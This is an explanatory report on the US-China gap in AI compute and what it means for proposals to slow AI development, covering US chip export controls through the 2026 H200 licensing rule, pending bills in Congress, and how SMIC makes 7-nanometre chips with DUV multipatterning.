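# The US-China gap in AI chips and what it means for slowing AI development

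## What the compute gap is and why it enters arguments about slowing AI

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It consists of chips, data centres and the power to run them. The United States and its allies have far more of it than China. Their firms design the strongest AI chips and make the manufacturing equipment and memory those chips depend on, while China is building its own chip industry to catch up. The compute gap is the ratio between the AI compute available to the two countries. Readers can interpret a figure for the gap only if they know whether it compares all the compute installed so far or only what each country added in the past year.

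In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading developers to slow down together and work on safety. President Donald Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He argued that China would benefit most if America slowed, in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. Others conclude the opposite, that America is far enough ahead in chips to have time to slow down.

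### What compute does

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The final run, which produces the finished model, takes a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs for released models. The rest paid for trying out ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

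The third use of compute, after training and experiments, is inference, which means running the finished model for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit that rates chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

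More compute speeds up AI progress by allowing bigger training runs and letting researchers test more ideas in a month. It also provides inference for research, because AI models now do part of the work and need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to better algorithms, and if the two are strong complements, a shortage of either holds back progress. Returns to compute probably diminish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between rival powers, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, ten times the compute gives about three times the pace, but nobody has measured the true figure.

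A follower may also need less compute than the leader did, since it can skip the experiments that failed. Progress that a follower gets from the leader's work is called diffusion. It can happen through published research, hired staff, theft or copied outputs, as in distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of skipped experiments in the accounts of two Chinese developers. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI, which fits. But it was only 12 percent at Z.ai, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo models. The idea is plausible, but the spending data don't yet show it.

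### How an AI chip gets made

The process starts with design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading American designers of AI chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese one. Their engineers use electronic design automation software, which simulates a circuit and turns it into instructions for a factory. The American firms Cadence and Synopsys lead the market for this software. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Huawei would find their tools harder to replace than Google's Android, because it had open-source code to build on for its phones and has almost none for chip design software.

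A lithography machine then prints the circuit on a silicon wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, each of which costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to an undated guide by the think tank MacroPolo. China cannot buy them. A factory with DUV machines can still produce fine detail by splitting one pattern into several simpler ones and exposing the wafer several times. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022.

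The factory is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. SMIC is its nearest Chinese counterpart. Some chips on every wafer are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields for 7-nanometre chips of 90 percent at TSMC and below 50 percent at SMIC. From a hypothetical wafer of 60 chips, TSMC would get 54 good ones and a foundry with a 45 percent yield would get 27, so the second foundry would have to process twice as many wafers for the same output.

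A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it from waiting. Only three companies make HBM at scale for the world market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip, making up about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

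TSMC packages the processor and memory stacks together by mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The processor leaves the foundry roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment.

The last stage is the data centre, where operators wire thousands of chips together and supply the power. OpenAI's computing used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Counting chips by owner can therefore miss who trains models on them, which matters when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

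The scarcest step in the supply chain limits how many AI chips can be made, and which step is scarcest changes over time. Packaging held American designers back in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Likewise, a Chinese foundry that doubles its output of processors doubles the output of AI chips only if there is enough memory for them.

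### Quality, output, stock and lag

People who say that China is "catching up" can mean at least four things, and they often slide from one to another.

People who cite the compute gap may mean the difference in quality between individual chips. In mid-2025, Nvidia's B200 did about three times as many calculations per second as Huawei's best chip, compared with a roughly tenfold difference between Chinese and Western chips in 2018. Comparing raw speed somewhat understates the gap, because memory bandwidth, the links between chips and the software all affect how much of that speed a developer can use. Blablová and Rahman report that developers found Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented.

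The compute gap may refer to the difference in how many chips the US and China each make or buy in a year. This is separate from chip quality, since a country can make mediocre chips in large numbers or design an excellent chip that it struggles to produce.

Installed stock is all the chips accumulated so far that still run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock was around 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. Counting chips without adjusting for quality distorts such totals. CSIS counted chips one for one when it projected a threefold American advantage for the end of 2025, but said the real gap was larger because the American chips were better.

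Finally, they may mean the models' capability lag, which is how many months ago the leading country first had models as capable as the follower's best models today.

Output and stock are the easiest two measures to confuse. This example uses invented numbers for two countries, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and assumes that no chip wears out.

| | A adds | A's stock | B adds | B's stock | Ratio of stocks |
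|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 10 to 1 |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 400 | 800 | 10 to 1 |

B's yearly additions quadruple between the first year and the third, so a newspaper in B could truthfully report a boom. A's additions quadruple too, so the ratio of stocks stays the same, while the absolute difference grows from 900 to 7,200. Suppose B does better in year 4, adding 1,600 while A adds 8,000. It would then be correct to say that the ratio of additions fell to 5 to 1, that the ratio of stocks fell only to about 6.7 to 1, and that the absolute difference in stocks grew to 13,600.

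A compute gap does not translate directly into a capability lag. In the example, B needs about 3.3 years of doubling to reach the stock that A had at the start, yet Chinese models trail American ones by months. This is partly because of diffusion and partly because no single model uses a whole country's chips. The second reason is CSIS's main point. It argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute in one laboratory, and it thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It expected this to get much harder by 2030, when one frontier model might take millions.

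### The objection in four premises

The objection to slowing down usually comes as a single sentence: if we slow down, China catches up. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. America's lead in AI models depends on its lead in compute.
2. Slowing down spends that lead.
3. China keeps going while America slows.
4. Being passed by China is dangerous.

The conclusion is that America should not slow down.

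Chhabra (2025) gave a typical statement of the view that the US lead depends on compute, telling a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it competes with Chinese developers. The claim is also limited to factors that can be controlled, and Washington can control chip sales more easily than the spread of ideas, even if ideas turn out to matter more. The same premise can also support slowing research, because if the lead does rest on chips, a government that slows research but continues installing chips keeps much of the basis for its lead.

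How quickly a leader loses its lead by slowing down depends on the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now. Catch-up time is easy to confuse with the capability lag, but it can be longer because the follower has less left to copy as it gets close. Suppose the follower is 10 points behind, gains half a point a month from its own research, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 1.5 points a month, which puts it a little under 7 months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower's monthly gain shrinks towards half a point, and by the formula in Gan's paper it needs about 11 months to catch up. The two figures would be closer together if the follower relied less on diffusion and more on its own research.

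The objection assumes only that China will keep developing AI, which is a weaker claim than that China is racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that talk of a race could start one. Their doubts are a fair reason not to assume the worst about Beijing, but ordinary commercial development would be enough for China to catch up with a leader that had stopped. China's foreign ministry responded to the September debate by criticising fear-driven calls to curb AI, NDTV Profit reported.

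People fear being passed because they think whoever first builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. Rendall and colleagues take that fear seriously, but they also fear that in a race both countries would lose control of what they build. So the four premises support the conclusion only if being passed is worse than whatever the slowdown was meant to prevent. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the US should compete hard for a healthy lead, then "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would want to use the lead that way and that China would let America get that far ahead without going to war.

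### Who slows, and what happens to the hardware

Proposals to slow AI differ in how far they go. Pacing means developing frontier AI, the most capable models, more slowly than is technically possible. A pause means halting advances in frontier capability for a fixed or open-ended period. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and policy plans, allows for pacing in the United States alone or internationally, and the objection applies very differently to the two.

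If only one country slows, the other gains on it every month. If both pause and keep their word, the distance between their models stays the same, and the premise that China keeps going is false. The worry is then that one side will cheat. The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks a pause, before the breach becomes decisive. A pause that both sides are willing to sign can still fail if that window is shorter than the time it takes to detect a breach and restart development.

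The other distinction is whether a pause also covers chips. Most proposals stop or slow research but let companies keep installing hardware. If both invented countries halt research at the start, with A at the frontier on a stock of 1,000, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. But early in year 4 B's stock passes the 1,000 that A started with, and a secret programme in B could then reach the frontier much faster than it could have on the first day. Compute overhang is compute that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress once the pause ends or fails. A joint freeze on new hardware would prevent it, but would require stopping a very large industry and checking that it has stopped. If A alone froze its hardware at 8,000 in year 3 while B kept doubling from 800, B would have the larger stock 3.3 years later.

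Nine cases test these premises. The American export controls, Huawei and SMIC's chip programme, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing show how far policy can maintain a compute gap. The record of the Chinese laboratories tests whether the lead in models depends on that gap. The proposals for an American slowdown, including Anthropic's wish to slow down while keeping chips from China, depend on how quickly slowing down would shrink the American lead. The AI Futures Project's Plan A and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would both have China stop too, but Plan A lets compute keep growing while the draft agreement freezes hardware. Gan models how long a joint pause could last before growing compute makes cheating too quick for others to respond to.

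## The US chip export controls, from October 2022 to the H200 licences

The US government's main tool for keeping the compute gap wide is a set of limits on which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences. For most controlled exports to China, it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it rejects an application unless it sees a good reason for an exception.

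The agency mostly tightened the rules until early 2025 and has since both tightened and loosened them. By 2026 the US government was willing to let China buy a chip that it had previously withheld, but the Chinese government was rejecting most of them.

### How the rules score a chip

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is roughly the same at either length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula and an example, in which a chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations per second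 at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The rule counts only the speed for dense calculations, which include the zeros. For Nvidia's chips of this generation, the dense speed is half the sparse speed.

Nvidia's H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion. Multiplying each speed by 8, the number of bits, gives scores of 15,832 and 2,368. The H100 also scores 15,832 because it has the same processor as the H200, with less and slower memory. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) reports a thirteenfold difference between the H200 and the H20 because it compares the H200's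 sparse speed of 3,958 trillion with the H20's dense speed of 296 trillion.

The rules also use performance density, which is the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The processor in each of the three chips has an area of about 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Density | Under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
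| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 19 | Controlled |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 19 | Controlled |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | Below every threshold |

A data-centre chip faces the strictest control if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips that score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20 falls outside both tiers because its score is 32 points below 2,400 and its density is slightly below 3.2.

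The rule includes density because buyers could otherwise get round the limit on total performance by buying many small chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would score 1,979, below 4,800, but the rule would still cover them because their density would still be about 19. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each piece would score 1,583 and the rule would not cover them. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be more expensive and slower.

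The score leaves out memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is. Inference often depends more on fast memory than on extra processing speed. Nvidia cut the H20's processing speed to 15 percent of the H100's but kept its memory fast.

### Tightening, 2022 to early 2025

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send advanced chips to China and restricted chipmaking equipment. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production there, so the rule affected engineers and service staff as well as exporters. Its stated reasons were military modernisation and surveillance, and it treated AI as an aid to nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and the tracking of citizens.

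The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a limit recorded in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second test made some sense, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. But Nvidia could get below that limit without slowing the processor, and it sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models.

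In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test for transfer speed and added one for performance density, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the density test addressed the risk that buyers would combine smaller chips to match a restricted one. The bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", Export Compliance Daily reported. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Without that extension, a Chinese firm could have bought the chips through a foreign subsidiary.

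The agency added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The memory limit is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, or 200 gigabytes per second for a stack covering 100 square millimetres. Each of the six stacks in an H200 moves about 800 gigabytes per second. The limit applies only to memory sold by itself. If the memory is attached to a processor, the processor's score decides whether the product needs a licence. The limit is aimed at companies such as Huawei that have a processor and need memory for it.

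The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. One required foundries to presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's score, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion). The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule and moved to rescind it, as a former congressman recounts approvingly in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

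### The H20 reversal and the January 2026 rule

Trump's team both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which effectively stopped sales, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). In August it signalled that it would grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by calling the chip Nvidia's "fourth-best".

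Four months later Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent surcharge. He said he had told President Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers would have used. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments.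 Military users may not buy the chips or use them remotely, and the exporter must name any remote users in China and several other countries.

Only exports from the United States qualify. A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to route its H200s through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes.

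The rule also capped volume. For each chip model, exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The binding text compares total performance scores, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. The cap applies to the running total since the model went on sale rather than to each year's exports.

The number of chips the rule allows depends on Nvidia's US sales of the H200, which Nvidia doesn't publish. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow it to sell about 1 million to China. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) think the rule could allow as many as 2 million. Either figure is large compared with what China already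 had.

### Washington allowed the H200 and Beijing blocked it

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered around two million H200s by January 2026, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*, which also relayed a Reuters report that Chinese customs was holding the chips at the border. In late February, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

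In March Beijing seemed to have changed its mind. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* reported that Nvidia was restarting production, and chief executive Jensen Huang said it had orders from many Chinese customers. But in April Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Chinese firm had bought any H200s yet. The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit* quoted his explanation that Beijing was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". In May Semafor reported that China had banned imports of some Nvidia chips.

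Beijing later let a small number of companies buy H200s in capped quantities. Nvidia had already taken a $400 million charge for unsold stock in the first half of the year because of the delay, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, and Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland.

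On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. The announcement came a day after the US government issued a new rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips, and days after Huang stepped down. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. The American cap might have allowed a million, but Chinese officials let in far fewer than Chinese companies had ordered. This is some evidence against the view that Beijing believes it is in a short race to superintelligence, since a government that expected chips to decide such a race within two years would have had a strong reason to take them. Beijing may have had other reasons to refuse, such as fear of being cut off again or of hidden access to the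 chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors". Beijing could also reverse the policy quickly if it became more worried about falling behind.

### Whether to sell, and how much

Supporters of selling chips to China want to keep the country dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to rework them to run on Huawei's chips. The more developers stay with CUDA, the fewer customers there are to fund Huawei's next chip and find faults in its software. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler made a version of this argument when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang has argued for years that conceding the Chinese market would hurt the United States.

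Supporters also argue that profits from China, which once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, can fund research that keeps the company ahead. Nvidia stands to gain from both arguments, though this doesn't make them wrong. A bigger problem for the argument from dependence is that it requires a buyer willing to become dependent, and Beijing showed throughout 2026 that it wasn't.

Opponents of selling H200s to China argue that the sales would shrink the compute gap. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the Huawei 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, and Phillips-Robins and Tan note that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the new policy cut the performance gap between the chips the rules block and those they allow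 from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that Nvidia's 16-bit performance doubles about every 1.4 years. If that pace continued and the ceiling stayed at 21,000, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about four years.

The effect of H200 sales depends on how many chips China would get, as well as on how good each one is. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Suppose America has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.4 million. These figures are invented but roughly in keeping with the world total. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so a million H200s would raise China's stock to 2.4 million and cut the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 5.8 to 1. Two million would cut it to about 4.1 to 1. The ratio would recover if America kept adding chips faster than China, but in the meantime two million H200s would have more than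 doubled Chinese laboratories' compute.

Phillips-Robins, who advised the Commerce Secretary in the Biden administration, and Tan assume that the Trump administration will allow some chip sales to China and ask how to make them less damaging. They propose limiting both the quality and the number of chips. Companies could sell chips no better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving China the benefit of Nvidia's faster progress. The government would set the number sold to meet a target ratio of US to Chinese compute, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1.

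With the invented figures, a target of 8 to 1 would let China have 1.75 million H100-equivalents in total, of which 350,000 could come from abroad. The allowance would grow as America installed more chips and shrink as Huawei made more. If America stopped adding hardware, the allowance would soon fall to zero.

A ratio is hard to apply because nobody knows China's stock well enough. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If each of the disputed 600,000 chips is worth three-quarters of an H100, the estimates differ by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than the allowance in the example. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge the problem and add that mistakes have lasting effects, because a chip sold on the basis of a bad estimate runs for years. They think policymakers who mainly fear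 underestimating China should choose a more conservative ratio. A ratio still seems a better target than a fixed score, because it measures what the policy is meant to protect.

### How long a control takes to affect models

After a ban on chip sales, a country can still use the chips it already has. One researcher estimates that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install new chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them and prepare it for release. A change in chip policy therefore affects new models after roughly one to two years. It can affect inference sooner, because a company can use new chips to serve more customers without training a model first.

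Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer than controls on chips to affect AI models. A foundry's output suffers only once it runs short of suitable machines, and the effect on models comes one to two years after that. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its EUV machines to China since 2019. The same researcher thinks it was apparent by 2023, four years later, that this was holding SMIC back, so the effect on models took five or six years. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip design software probably fall in between.

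Stockpiles add to the delay. DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied in part on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the October 2023 rule, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. When companies asked the agency for more warning before new controls took effect, it replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile key equipment. Chinese firms still bought a good deal of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, and by one estimate Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

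If advanced AI comes in 2029, a chip control that began in January 2027 would affect Chinese models in about 2028, just in time to matter. A new equipment control would not affect them until about 2032. The EUV ban, an equipment control already in force, is limiting Chinese chips now, and lifting it would not help China for several years. Some people conclude that chip policy acts too late to matter if advanced AI comes soon, but on this timetable that is true only of new equipment controls.

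The objection also depends on the date of advanced AI being fixed. If governments or companies slowed development by a few years, equipment controls that would otherwise have come too late would start to matter. New equipment controls are therefore very important for anyone who wants a long slowdown, even though someone who expects advanced AI very soon and opposes any slowdown has good reason to ignore them.

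### Whether the controls sped up China's own industry

The most common complaint about the controls is that they gave China a reason to build products it used to buy. Soon after the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning to the agency that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American exports. The former congressman, writing in Townhall, compares the chip rules with a 1998 law he voted for that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts.

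Something similar appears to have happened with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from less than 10 percent in 2021 to more than 25 percent now, Hindustan Times reports.

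Jin and colleagues found that developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them more often around major American policy changes. Weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute. Jin and colleagues report these changes as associations and don't claim that the controls caused them. Still, more efficient methods would make a given compute gap matter less.

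China wanted self-reliance before the controls. Jin and colleagues themselves find it among the national priorities in the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. Beijing also kept favouring its own suppliers after Washington offered to sell the H200, which suggests that it wants self-reliance even when it can buy American chips. But the earlier controls may also explain that preference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, and a government that has lost its supply once may refuse to rely on it again even when sales resume. Selling chips now would not necessarily reverse the effect of the controls.

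Market share is also a poor measure of success when the government has shut out the competition. A country might buy 900,000 foreign chips a year and make 100,000 of its own. If a ban cuts its foreign supply to 100,000 and it then makes 400,000, the domestic share rises from 10 to 80 percent, but the country gets half as many chips as before. The controls widened the compute gap if they kept more chips out of China than they prompted it to make. An American advantage of around 10 to 1 suggests that they did, though nobody can observe how many chips China would have made without the controls.

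A ban on chips gives Huawei a protected home market, which encourages it to expand, while limits on equipment make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to do so. Industry insiders put yields at about 40 percent when Chinese factories make advanced chips on older lithography machines, compared with the usual 80 percent, and David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. The satellite comparison is weakest for equipment, because other countries could already build satellites in 1998, whereas ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. The controls probably sped up China's efforts at self-reliance, but the limits on equipment have held down what those efforts produce.

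### The bills in Congress

Three bills would tighten the rules and put them into law, making them harder for an administration to change than the H200 policy was. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add all three to the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version contained them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and a scandal around Huang had given them new momentum. The White House had commented on the drafts but had not endorsed them.

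The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over chip exports. The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, would require chip security mechanisms that the Semiconductor Industry Association calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and its effects could last longest. It would give Washington 150 days, and in some cases up to 90 more, to persuade allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on their companies' equipment. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, some of which ASML can still sell to China, as well as repairs, software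 updates and other services for machines at designated Chinese factories. Limits on servicing could affect Chinese foundries well before a ban on new sales did, because they would apply to machines the foundries already rely on.

The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the act from passing. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China, and its chief financial officer argues that the act would speed up Chinese rivals. The company would lose business, but the argument has some force. A pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, the machines would pass to a Chinese firm that could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. The act would also affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which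 are used in cars and consumer electronics, and would need DUV machines to make more. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects China to retaliate against new controls by restricting rare earths.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three export-control bills be added to the annual defence bill. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal also cites Bloomberg's reporting that the final text could appear within days. None of the three bills is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

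## Huawei and SMIC: making AI chips without the best machines

The MATCH Act would restrict the machines on which SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre processors. Huawei's Chinese rivals therefore depend on it too. Huawei also needs fast memory, which it used to get from South Korea. In 2026, a shortage of memory limited Huawei's output more than a shortage of processors did.

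### Printing a layer in several passes

A chip consists of dozens of layers. To make one, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light on it through a mask that carries the pattern, develops the film like a photograph and etches the pattern into the material below. The best DUV machines can separate lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart. (The "7" is the name of a generation and doesn't match the size of anything on the chip.)

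One way round this is to divide the pattern between two masks. The first carries every other line and the second carries the lines in between, so each exposure only has to separate lines 80 nanometres apart. Another way is to print widely spaced lines, grow a thin wall on each side of every line, and remove the lines, which leaves two walls for each line printed. Doing this twice, which engineers call quadruple patterning, leaves four.

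The extra passes take time, because the factory has to repeat the etching, cleaning and measuring. They also lower the yield. Each new pattern must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or some wires will touch and others will fail to connect. Tom's Hardware describes quadruple patterning as prone to these alignment problems. A speck of dust or a bad etch can also ruin a chip on any pass. If each pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 20 extra passes would spoil about 18 percent.

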